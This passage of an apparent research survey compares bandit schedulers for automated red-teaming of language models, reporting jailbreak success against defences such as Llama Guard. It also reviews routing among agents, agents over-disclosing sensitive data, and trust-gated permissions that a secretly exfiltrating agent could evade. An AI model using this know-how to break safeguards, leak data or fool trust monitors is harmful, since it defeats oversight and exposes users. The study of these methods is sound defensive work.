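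The experiments used three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, and were repeated on GPT-5.2 with each of three defences. Backtranslation infers the user's real request from the model's answer. SmoothLLM checks whether the model behaves the same way when the request is worded slightly differently. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe.

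The simplest scheduler uses one fixed order for all requests. It ranks the attacks by how often they succeeded on 50 other requests with no defence in place. Thompson sampling starts from the same history but learns as it goes. It turns an attack's historical success rate p into the belief

Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1)

The 5 is the strength of the prior, so the history counts as much as five new results. The added ones keep either Beta parameter from being zero. An attack with a historical rate of 0.6 starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. If it then fails three times, the distribution becomes Beta(4, 6) and the mean falls to 0.40. Before each request, the scheduler draws one value from each attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by these values. It updates the distributions only for the attacks it tried, and the results affect only later requests.

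The remaining two schedulers use another language model, GPT-4o, to rank the attacks for each request. GPT-4o receives the request, the historical rates, and short descriptions of the attacks and the target. One scheduler keeps this ranking unchanged, and the other adjusts it based on results from earlier requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which an attack succeeded at the first attempt and within five attempts.

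| Target | Fixed order | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o ranking | GPT-4o ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 59 / 90 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27 / 54 | 27.6 / 55 |
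| GPT-5.2 with Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 34.6 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, past results predicted very well which attacks would work. The fixed order succeeded at the first attempt on 92% of requests, compared with 86.2% for Thompson sampling, which kept trying attacks that were usually worse. Thompson sampling trailed the fixed order by even more on Gemma-4-26B.

The prior's low strength probably made this loss larger. With a strength of 5, an attack with a historical rate of 0.6 gets a higher draw than one with a rate of 0.8 about 27% of the time. If the history counted as 50 results, one for each earlier request, this would happen less than 2% of the time. But a stronger prior is slower to correct. With a strength of 50, three failures would lower the mean for the 0.6 attack only from 0.60 to 0.56. The experiment used a strength of 5 throughout, so it doesn't show which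 value is best.

The defences made the history less reliable because they stopped some attacks more effectively than others. With Llama Guard in place, the attack previously ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most successful. The fixed order's success rate within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%.

Thompson sampling recovered some of the loss, but not consistently. With Backtranslation, it raised first-attempt success from 12% to 25.4%, but within five attempts it did no better than the fixed order. With Llama Guard, it gained little at the first attempt and 6.4 percentage points within five. With SmoothLLM, it was slightly worse at the first attempt and 3.8 points better within five. The small amount of data may partly explain these modest gains, since a hundred requests with five attempts each produce at most 500 results, or about 17 per attack.

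### Starting without a history

A team testing a new kind of system may have no history. The researchers simulated this by giving Thompson sampling a uniform prior and the fixed-order scheduler a random order. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt for 40% of requests and the random order for 5%. The rates were 78% and 15% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 47% and 18% on Gemma-4-26B.

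These gaps may overstate the gain, because the random order seems to have been a single shuffle used for every request. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order succeeded on 15% of first attempts but on 72% of requests within three attempts. With a new shuffle for each request, the expected success rate within three attempts would be at most three times the first-attempt rate, or about 45%. The low first-attempt rates therefore depend partly on which attack happened to come first.

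A comparison with the earlier Thompson sampling results avoids this problem. On GPT-5.2, the scheduler's first-attempt success rate was 40% without a history and 43.2% with one, so it learned quickly which attack to put first. It was slower to learn which attacks to try next, since its success rate within five attempts was 64% without the history and 77.6% with it.

The order of the requests also matters, because early results affect every later choice. Across five different orders in each of the six settings, Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points. The variation was 8 points with SmoothLLM, where Thompson sampling's average lead over the fixed order was only 3.8 points, so a team that runs one campaign could easily find that it did worse than the fixed order. The results without a history are all whole percentages of 100 requests, so they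 probably come from one order each and deserve less confidence.

All these results measure how quickly a tester can break the model on a given request. This is a sensible way to judge how well a model resists an attacker with five tries, but it is less useful for a team that wants a list of flaws, because testing on each request stops at the first success and the same attack may succeed on dozens of requests.

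### Letting a language model rank the attacks

GPT-4o's rankings helped most when the history was misleading. Against the Backtranslation defence, they raised first-attempt success from 12% to 31% before the scheduler had learned anything from the target. The prompt described the target model but not the defence, so the improvement probably came from matching attacks to requests, or from an instruction to put different kinds of attack near the top of the ranking.

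The version with feedback gives each attack the score

score = (31 − rank) + ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures))

and tries the attacks with the highest scores first. The feedback has only a small effect on this score. An attack with nine failures and no successes loses ln 10 = 2.3 points, which moves it down about two places in a list of 30.

Feedback helps when GPT-4o's ranking is nearly right. With Llama Guard, it raised first-attempt success from 5% to 14%. It also made the scheduler less sensitive to the order of requests, with success within five attempts varying by at most 2 percentage points. But the effect seems too small to correct a poor ranking. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a history, GPT-4o's ranking succeeded at the first attempt on 47% of requests with or without feedback, while Thompson sampling reached 78%.

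GPT-4o's help also uses tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for language models. On undefended GPT-5.2, the version with feedback used 2,446 tokens per request on attacks, compared with 3,535 for the fixed order. It saved 1,089 tokens on attacks but used 11,885 on ranking. About 90% of the input for the rankings came from a cache, because most of the prompt stays the same from one request to the next. Providers usually charge less for cached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and both models charged the same, the ranking would still cost as much as about 2,300 full-price tokens, more than twice what it saved.

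Thompson sampling used 2,426 tokens on attacks and none on ranking, and its first-attempt success rate was almost as high (43.2% against 44%), so it was clearly the more efficient choice for this target. With Llama Guard, GPT-4o's ranking with feedback succeeded at the first attempt more than twice as often as Thompson sampling, so the extra tokens may be worthwhile.

### How CART chooses its tests

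CART has a harder task because it has to write its tests as well as choose them. Its arms are 12 default risk categories:

- prompt injection
- jailbreak susceptibility
- hallucination
- model-identity exposure (revealing or inventing facts about the model's origin)
- uncertainty calibration (failing to admit what it doesn't know)
- over-refusal (refusing safe requests)
- goal drift (pursuing a subgoal that the user didn't want)
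- cascading hallucination (building on an earlier falsehood)
- permission creep
- oversight erosion (human review that comes too late or is too shallow)
- skill supply-chain risk (a harmful plugin or update)
- domain-knowledge weaponisation (specialist knowledge that makes harm easier)

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the rule for choosing each test worked as follows:

1. After 2, 6, 10 and every fourth test from then on, look for a stored case and have the test-writing model adapt it.
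2. Early in the run, use the other tests to go through the categories in order.
3. After that, pick the category by Thompson sampling.
4. Choose an attack style at random. In 55% of cases, leave out the styles meant for broad coverage.

In a run of 99 tests under this rule, the first 12 covered the categories and found no failures. Test 13 found one in the cascading hallucination category. CART spent 58 of the last 87 tests on the two weakest categories, whereas an equal split would have given them about 15. The run confirms that the bandit concentrates on weak categories, but it was not compared with an equal split, so we don't know whether this found more failures.

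Although the bandit ignores severity, CART calculates a risk score for each failure:

risk = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × reach + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Severity, reach and reproducibility run from 1 to 5, and the judge's confidence runs from 0 to 1. A critical failure with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 0.9 gets a risk of 4.5. A trivial failure that is certain and easy to reproduce, with scores of 1, 1, 5 and 1, gets 2.6. Each adds one to its category's failure count, so they count equally in the bandit. The test-writing model receives the risk scores and instructions to aim for high ones, so severity can affect what a test contains without affecting how many tests a category gets.

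### What CART found

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with three families of stored cases. The Frontier family has 76 cases, mostly from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. The JAH family combines 760 cases from three benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks. The Agentic family has 3,254 cases in which an agent uses imitation tools. Each run had 1,000 tests for the first two families and 3,200 for the third. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged them.

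As a baseline, the researchers sent the stored prompts to the same models unchanged. They report that CART produced a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score for every model with a baseline. The difference was largest for agents, where the stored prompts caused almost no failures and CART caused a substantial number in every model. Models that did well on text alone did not always do well with tools. Gemini, Grok and GPT seemed more vulnerable as agents than in the text tests.

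The failures often differed from those the stored cases were about. The JAH cases come from benchmarks of harmful requests, but jailbreak susceptibility had one of the lowest failure rates, while model-identity exposure, over-refusal, hallucination and uncertainty calibration had high ones. A higher total failure rate in this family could therefore mislead a team mainly concerned about dangerous answers.

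In the Frontier family, most tests went to uncertainty calibration and cascading hallucination, although tests for model-identity exposure failed most often. Thompson sampling alone should eventually favour the category with the highest failure rate. The mismatch may arise because the overall figures combine models with different results, or because the scheduled use of stored cases affected the mix of tests. Among the agent tests, malicious tool registration (an agent accepts a harmful tool that someone has added), which is not one of the default 12 categories, received the most tests and produced the most failures.

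CART also missed some weaknesses that the unchanged prompts revealed. For the JAH family, Zhang and colleagues report average risk scores for each ability tested, and three abilities have scores for both methods on all seven models. CART's score was higher in 13 of these 21 comparisons and lower in 8. In tool governance, which means using tools only within the authority given, CART found no failures in Claude, Gemini, GPT or Kimi, while the unchanged prompts revealed some in all four. The researchers do not report how many tests each score is based on, so CART may have run only a few there.

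### Whether the bandit was responsible

None of CART's experiments isolates the bandit's effect. The baseline uses no test-writing model, attack styles or memory of earlier results, and it takes the stored cases in a set order. CART changes all of this at once. Its advantage could come entirely from rewriting the prompts, and an equal split among categories might have found just as many failures.

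A suitable control would use the same test-writing model, stored cases and judge but take the categories in rotation. Another could keep the bandit but send stored prompts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how much each component of CART contributes. They also give no confidence intervals, so it isn't clear how much of the variation between runs is due to chance.

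The unchanged agent prompts almost never caused a failure, which suggests that rewriting them was important. When prompts in every category are this ineffective, the bandit cannot achieve much by choosing between categories.

### The test writer and the judge

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on which models write and judge the tests. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the only target and used the same Frontier cases. Each of seven models wrote tests and was paired with each of the seven as judge, with one run for each of the 49 pairings. The table shows each model's average failure rate as writer and as judge, and the failure rate it reported when judging Kimi's answers to the unchanged prompts.

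| Model | As test writer, average over seven judges | As judge, average over seven test writers | As judge of the unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.7% | 28.0% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 2.8% |

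The same target's measured failure rate ranged from 8.1%, when Gemini wrote the tests and Claude judged, to 77%, when GPT-5.5 wrote them and Gemini judged. The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the pairings, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The other 20.5% came from particular combinations of writer and judge and from chance, which cannot be separated because each pairing was run only once.

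Every pairing used the same selection rule, so the bandit's design cannot explain the range. Claude wrote the tests in the main experiments, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 in this one nearly tripled the average failure rate. A team that wants to find more failures should probably compare test-writing models before it puts much effort into the scheduler. A study of schedulers also needs to use the same test writer and judge throughout, because changes in either could easily hide the scheduler's effect.

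The reason GPT-5.5 did so well is less clear. Its tests may have been better at exposing weaknesses, or they may have produced more borderline answers that some judges counted as failures. With GPT-5.5 as the test writer, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77% when Gemini did. The seven judges saw different sets of tests, because each one's verdicts influenced which tests came next. The rates levelled off at different values towards the end of these runs, which reached 285 tests, so longer runs would probably not have removed the disagreement.

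As a separate check on the judges, six other models reviewed 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was test writer, target and judge. They agreed with Kimi's pass-or-fail verdicts 98.9% of the time. This is good agreement, but only 17.5% of the tests in that run were failures, so a reviewer who passed every answer would have agreed about 82.5% of the time. The reviewers could also see Kimi's original judgments, which may have influenced them. Reviewing the tests that GPT-5.5 wrote would have been more informative, because those produced the largest differences between judges.

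### Two experiments with a control for the bandit

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the bandit directly. The bandit chooses among ten arms, each a separate version of a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to write one style of attack. Its reward is 1 if a safety model classifies the target's answer as unsafe.

The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B tested all four combinations, with or without the training and with or without the bandit. Without the bandit, the system chose a style at random. The figures are success rates on the first attempt.

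| | Random style | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attack writer | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attack writers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12.4 percentage points when the attack writer was untrained, but only 2.9 when the writers were trained. The test set had 104 requests, so 2.9 points is three requests. The gain was probably smaller because training made most of the styles fairly effective, which left less to gain from choosing well among them. The success measure is also crude, because it counts any answer without words typical of a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

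Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices also show which styles a model is most vulnerable to. Their results give reason for caution, because UCB and epsilon-greedy favoured the same style on only one of the four models they were run on. On GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy chose one style 71.3% of the time, while UCB chose it 10.3% of the time and preferred another. Epsilon-greedy may simply have settled early on a style that worked.

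Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a contextual bandit to choose from a much larger set of options. Other researchers had collected about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics, which can be paired in more than 670 million ways. The system uses a small neural network to predict a pair's chance of success from a numerical description of the two texts, whereas LinUCB uses a weighted sum of features.

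In each round, the system picks 500 combinations at random and chooses one by Thompson sampling, taking each draw from a distribution around the network's prediction. Another language model then writes the attack. The control uses the same attack writer and judge but chooses a combination at random. The table shows the number of successful attacks in 10,000 rounds, followed by the number of different requests among them.

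| Target | Random choice | Bandit with more exploration | Bandit with less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

On Llama-3-70B, the bandit with less exploration had five times as many successes as random choice, but it succeeded on only 22% more requests because it mostly retried requests that had already worked, using new tactics. The version with more exploration had about a third as many successes but covered 26% more requests. Less exploration therefore suits a team collecting many examples to train a filter, while more exploration suits a team looking for a wide range of weaknesses. Even the number of different requests overstates the number of weaknesses, since one weakness can make a model fail on many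 requests.

The comparison is much cleaner than CART's, and the gains are large, but the same judge counted the successes and supplied the bandit's rewards. The bandit may therefore have learned partly to find answers that this judge wrongly marks as unsafe. A further test used a different judge and allowed up to 150 attempts on each of 400 requests. The bandit succeeded on all of them with Mistral-7B and on 93.4% with Llama-3-70B, but this test had no random-choice control.

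Zymet and colleagues also tested whether a bandit trained on one model could attack another. A low-exploration bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attacks on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself. Results from one model can therefore be a useful starting point for testing another, but here more than half of the gain over random choice came from training on the target.

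### Choosing which model writes the tests

Since the test writer can matter so much, a team might want to choose it by experiment. Jones and colleagues tried this with their forecasts of rare behaviour. In their setup, a tester has a fixed amount of computing and wants to find the prompt most likely to produce a specific harmful answer. The tester can use Claude 3.5 Haiku to write many prompts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write fewer, better ones. They assumed that a Sonnet prompt takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as a Haiku prompt.

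The tester first gets between 100 and 1,000 prompts from each model and uses them to forecast how likely that model's best prompt would be to produce the harmful answer if the model received the whole budget. For example, if a Sonnet prompt costs 10 times as much as a Haiku prompt and the budget covers 50,000 Haiku prompts, the tester chooses between 50,000 prompts from Haiku and 5,000 from Sonnet.

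This is a single decision after a trial, so it is not a bandit, but it addresses a problem that ordinary bandits handle badly. A bandit rewarded for each success favours the model with the better average, while this tester cares only about the best prompt. A model with a poor average can still be the right choice if it is cheap enough to produce many more prompts.

The forecasts identified the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' best prompts differed by more than a factor of 100, so many of the mistakes made little difference. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and the error grew with the number of prompts they covered. This probably biased the choice towards Haiku, because the same budget always buys more Haiku prompts and its forecast therefore has to extend further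 beyond the trial.

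## Experiments on routing under constraints

Researchers have tested constrained routers much less than fuzzers, and nearly always with stored answers, simulated users or invented tasks. Such experiments can show whether a router stays within the limit its designers chose. Most provide little evidence about leaks, because the limit is on poor answers.

### A router that tracks its shortfall

The router of Anjarlekar and colleagues has to satisfy users on a minimum share of all requests, while spending as little as possible. After each answer, the user reports whether it was satisfactory. The router predicts this from a list of numbers, x, that describes both the request and the candidate model:

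chance of satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−xᵀθ))

As in LinUCB, θ is a list of weights learned from results. The formula turns the weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 2.9 gives about 95%.

The fallback model is outside this formula. The router treats the fallback's satisfaction rate as known and as equal for all requests. It also knows every model's price. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

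price − λ × (highest plausible chance of satisfaction)

and then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (target + buffer − Y))

Here Y is 1 if the answer satisfied the user and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. This is the primal-dual method for long-term budgets, with λ now tracking how far satisfaction has fallen behind the target. When λ is zero, the router picks the cheapest model, and as λ rises, it will pay more for a model that is more likely to satisfy the user.

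With a target of 90% and a buffer of 0.02, an unsatisfactory answer raises λ by 0.92η and a satisfactory one lowers it by 0.08η. It therefore takes 11.5 satisfactory answers to offset one unsatisfactory answer, and λ stays level only if 92% of answers are satisfactory.

The buffer has to make up for the shortfall in satisfied users while λ rises from zero. In an invented example, a cheap model costs 0.1 and satisfies 80% of users, while the fallback costs 0.6 and satisfies 95%. Even if the router knew both rates, it would use the cheap model until λ reached 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.3. With the step size of about 0.16 that Anjarlekar and colleagues used for 1,000 requests, λ would take about 175 requests to reach that level. The cheap model would satisfy 140 of those users, 21 fewer than the buffered target requires.

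From then on, the router would keep satisfaction at 92% by sending about four in five requests to the fallback. A buffer of 0.02 adds only 20 successes over 1,000 requests, so the final total would be about 899, and whether the router reached 900 would depend largely on chance. With the buffer of 0.047 used in the experiments, the total would be about 926.

Like other long-term limits, this one does not protect early users. In the example, 35 of the first 175 answers are unsatisfactory, twice the rate the target allows.

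### Results with simulated users

In the main simulation, the router chose among five models for 1,000 requests. It had to satisfy users on at least 80% of requests in at least 95% of runs, and it reached 80% in almost every run. When Anjarlekar and colleagues removed the buffer, the router became cheaper but reached 80% in almost no runs. The invented example suggests that this happens because nothing makes up for the early shortfall. Without a buffer, the expected total in that example would be about 879 instead of 900. Removing the updates to λ had the same effect, since nothing then offsets the higher price of a better model.

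The mathematical guarantee does not cover this simulation. For 95% confidence, the theorem uses a buffer of 14.8/√T, where T is the number of requests. With 1,000 requests the buffer is 0.47, so the router would have to satisfy users an impossible 127% of the time. With a target of 90% and a fallback rate of 95%, the buffer must be below 0.05, which requires more than about 88,000 requests.

Anjarlekar and colleagues also cut the uncertainty bonus to 0.5% of its theoretical size. At that size it covered 83.4% of the prediction errors they observed, far fewer than the theory assumes. The simulations are therefore evidence for a tuned version of the algorithm, and a company would have to tune its own version before real users depended on it.

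A further experiment tested the router on five current language models and 100 requests from WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users. Another model, Muse Glimmer, rated each answer for correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety. The experiment used fixed weights to combine the six ratings into a probability that the user would be satisfied, then drew the users' responses at random. The router used DeepSeek-V4-Flash more when the target was strict, and shifted towards Qwen3.8-27B, the cheapest of the five, as the target became looser.

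This confirms that the router responds sensibly to its target, but no person judged the answers. The formula includes safety, but because it adds up the weighted ratings, an answer with a poor safety rating can still have a high chance of satisfaction if it is clear, complete and relevant.

In another simulation, three users with different preferences made the same requests. Keeping a separate record for each user cost less than pooling their results, and both methods met the target. This suggests a trade-off for security, since separate records fit each user better but contain less evidence about each agent.

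### Routers with and without a limit

SLARouter, which Woisetschläger and colleagues published in 2026, is also designed to keep costs down while guaranteeing user satisfaction. Anjarlekar and colleagues compared their router with a version of this design and two others over 1,000 simulated runs. The SLARouter version cost more because it ignored the details of each request. A router modelled on BaRP, which has no constraint, missed the required reliability, as did one that constrained only expected satisfaction. A router can meet the target on average and still miss it in many runs. The comparison shows the value of using context and constraining actual results, but it is weaker evidence about the original SLARouter and BaRP because Anjarlekar and colleagues built all the versions themselves.

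Wei and colleagues built a router called BaRP, with a reward that combines quality and price. They trained it on stored benchmark results, showing it only the result of the model it chose. On new questions from the five kinds of task used in training, BaRP's average score was 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's results. On three kinds of task not used in training, BaRP scored 66.1% and the largest model 64.5%. Averaged over all eight kinds, BaRP's cost per request was about a seventh of the largest model's.

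BaRP's lead over the largest model on familiar tasks came almost entirely from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which BaRP scored 43.0% and the largest model 29.2%. On the other four sets, the two scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other. BaRP's main achievement was therefore to match an expensive model at a much lower price.

BaRP's router explores only during training, on stored answers, where a bad choice harms nobody. This is an advantage for security, although Wei and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. In service the router always picks the model it rates highest, so it cannot discover that a model has changed unless someone trains it again. The training was also easier than live learning would be, because it went through the same questions 100 times and the router could try several models on one question.

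### Choosing among agents by context

Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, moves from single models to teams of agents that pass work to one another. Each agent keeps a Beta belief about every other agent's success rate for each skill and type of task. Task types combine three levels of difficulty, whether the task depends on other steps, and whether it needs tools. An agent's score is

score = mean of belief − 0.5 × standard deviation of belief

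where the standard deviation measures how uncertain the belief is. The agent in charge passes a subtask on only if another agent's score is more than 0.05 above its own. UCB1 adds a bonus for uncertainty, while CADMAS-CTX subtracts a penalty, so an agent with little evidence behind it is less likely to receive work.

Qiao tested CADMAS-CTX with three agents based on GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. CADMAS-CTX answered 44.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for static profiles, which ignore the type of task, and 35.4% for the default method of AutoGen, a widely used framework for teams of agents. CADMAS-CTX used 5.1 model calls per question, compared with 4.5 for static profiles and 18.4 for AutoGen.

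The reported GAIA figures are inconsistent. Qiao gives 54 questions at the easiest level, 25 at the middle level and 86 at the hardest. Given the reported accuracies on the easiest and hardest levels, CADMAS-CTX would need about 31 correct answers on the 25 middle questions to reach 44.2% overall. The figures would be possible if Qiao had swapped the last two counts. In that case, the most striking result, a rise from 5.1% to 18.0% on the hardest questions, would amount to about three more correct answers per run.

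The other main test ran two agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software problems. One agent was good at quick local edits and the other at changes that affect a whole project.

| Method | All problems solved | Isolated problems | Problems with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static profiles | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Thompson sampling by type of task | 25.1% | 31.9% | 15.6% |
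| Mean by type of task, no penalty | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| CADMAS-CTX | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from problems with dependencies. Static profiles often sent these to the quick editor because of its good record on isolated problems. Keeping separate records for the two types corrected much of this, and the penalty helped further. Again, the overall rates do not quite match the results for the two types. About 185 problems were isolated and 115 had dependencies, which would give overall rates of 23.0% for static profiles and 30.2% for CADMAS-CTX, a gap of about 7 percentage points instead of 9.

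These results make it plausible that a router should keep separate records for different types of task, but they come from a single-author preprint and contain unexplained inconsistencies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also date from 2024. Newer agents solve many more of these problems and may differ less in their strengths, in which case routing would help less.

### When caution excludes a good agent

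A penalty for uncertainty can keep a new agent from ever receiving work. Suppose a new agent has the belief Beta(1.6, 0.4) and an established agent has Beta(80, 20). Both beliefs have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.23 and 0.04:

- New agent: 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.68
- Established agent: 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.78

The router picks the established agent, adds the result to that agent's record and leaves its estimate of the new agent unchanged. As long as the established agent keeps succeeding about 80% of the time, the new agent never gets a task. If the new agent would have succeeded 95% of the time, the company loses about 15 successes per 100 tasks indefinitely.

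A single successful trial could end this lock-in. It would change the belief about the new agent to Beta(2.6, 0.4) and raise its score to 0.782, slightly above the established agent's 0.780. Even without that trial, the new agent would go first if the router added the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, because it would score 0.92 and the established agent 0.82. Thompson sampling would also pick the new agent about 64% of the time without the trial.

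The example also contradicts Qiao's claim that the regret of CADMAS-CTX grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Such a guarantee depends on trying uncertain agents often enough, and a rule that lowers an agent's score for uncertainty may never try them. The problem does not appear in Qiao's simulations because caution works well in them. In the test with an unfamiliar type of task, the untried specialists succeeded 35% of the time and the generalist 40%. CADMAS-CTX made no mistakes because it never chose a specialist, but the same behaviour would have been wrong every time if the specialists had succeeded 60% of the time.

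Routers designed to take in new models handle uncertainty differently. StageRoute, from *Keeping Up with the Models* (Li and Li, 2025), updates its set of deployed models at fixed intervals. It ranks candidates by their highest plausible quality and lowest plausible cost, so a newly released model has a good chance of a trial. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) assume in their analysis that every model keeps some minimum chance of selection. With a minimum of 1%, a new agent would get at least about 100 of the next 10,000 tasks.

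Neither design limits harm, so if 5% of the tasks were confidential contracts, about five of those 100 would be too. A company could apply the minimum only to public material and use isolated tests for the rest. If the new agent in the example passed 46 of 50 such tests, and the company gave the results full weight, the company's belief about the agent would become Beta(47.6, 4.4) and the agent's score would be 0.90, so the penalty would no longer exclude it. An agent could also escape lock-in by exaggerating its abilities, because the starting beliefs in CADMAS-CTX come from the agents' own claims.

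Sridhar and colleagues also use results for one model to estimate how others would have done, a link that separate agents usually lack. After each request, a predictor trained on past data makes these estimates for some of the unused models. In their analysis, estimates for four other models reduce the effective number of models to explore from ten to two. Errors in the predictor add to the regret, so Sridhar and colleagues propose a second version that also runs an ordinary bandit and shifts towards whichever does better. A company could try to predict leaks in the same way, but it would need past data that contained leaks.

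### Trust between agents and what they disclose

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which an agent disclosed more than a task required. In each conversation, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. For example, a project manager might need the total payroll for a budget, while the agent with the records could also reveal names, individual salaries and home addresses. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

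The experiment consisted of 1,488 conversations based on 19 invented situations. The table gives over-exposure rates for four models, with DeepSeek tested in three frameworks for running teams of agents.

| Model and framework | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
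| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

More trust led to more over-exposure in every row. Part of this rise was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it gave. The figures therefore measure how much exposure follows when designers let trust relax those controls, not whether agents relax them on their own.

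Xu and colleagues also state that higher trust made tasks more successful, but they give no evidence for this. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are the same as its over-exposure rates, and they define no separate measure of success. A trade-off between usefulness and exposure is plausible, but this study measured only exposure.

The choice of framework affected disclosure nearly as much as the choice of model. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of conversations under AgentScope and 38% under AutoGen. A router should therefore not use an agent's leak record in one framework to predict its leaks in another.

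Two defences reduced exposure at high trust but did not eliminate it. One divided the sensitive information among several agents, and the other added a guardian agent to check answers before release. Dividing the information lowered Llama-3-8B's exposure rate from 71% to 38% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 39%, while the guardian agent lowered them to 36% and 40%. At low trust, dividing the information raised exposure, from 5% to 15% for Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages between agents, which counted as slight exposure under their strict measure.

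Exposure was higher for urgent or unexpected requests (41%) than for impersonation attempts (20%). Tests that use only obvious attacks could therefore make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary work.

### Permissions that can be withdrawn

An eligible set usually stays the same until someone changes the rules. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose permissions that the system recalculates at every step, such as the right to call a tool or change a file. The system keeps a trust score for each of five aspects of an agent: the reliability of what it claims, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its conduct towards others and its compliance with rules. Each score comes from repeated checks, and with the settings in the paper's simulation a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one. For an agent that passes a share r of its checks,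 the score settles at

r / (r + 3(1 − r))

An agent that passes 90% of the checks ends up with a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% with about 0.13.

Low reliability also reduces the usable trust in the other four aspects. The system combines all five into one score that depends mostly on the weakest. It grants a permission only if the combined score and any aspects required for that permission are above set thresholds. If a score later falls too low, the agent loses the permission at the next step. An agent that starts failing the reliability checks therefore cannot keep a risky permission through good behaviour alone.

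The evidence comes from a numerical simulation of one agent, without a language model. The agent passed about 90% of all checks until step 80. Its pass rate on reliability checks then dropped to 30%, while it continued to behave agreeably. The system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average.

This speed seems to depend on a threshold close to the agent's normal score. The formula for updating trust would lower the reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.68 in three steps, and would need about ten steps to bring it to the threshold of 0.55. The combined score must therefore have been near 0.55 before anything went wrong. An honest agent could probably also have lost its permission after a few failed checks in a row, but Nipu and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

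Three steps can also be too many, since an agent can leak a contract in one step. The system detects a compromised agent only if the compromise affects something the system checks. An agent that gave accurate answers while secretly copying documents elsewhere could keep high scores in all five aspects.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation* (April 2026) proposes a way to delegate tasks among agents, but its first version contains no experiments.

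### What the limits measured

None of these studies tested a learning router on sensitive tasks with a limit on security harm.

| Study | What it limited or measured | Test | Sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjarlekar and colleagues | Share of satisfactory answers | Simulations; 100 real requests with simulated users | No |
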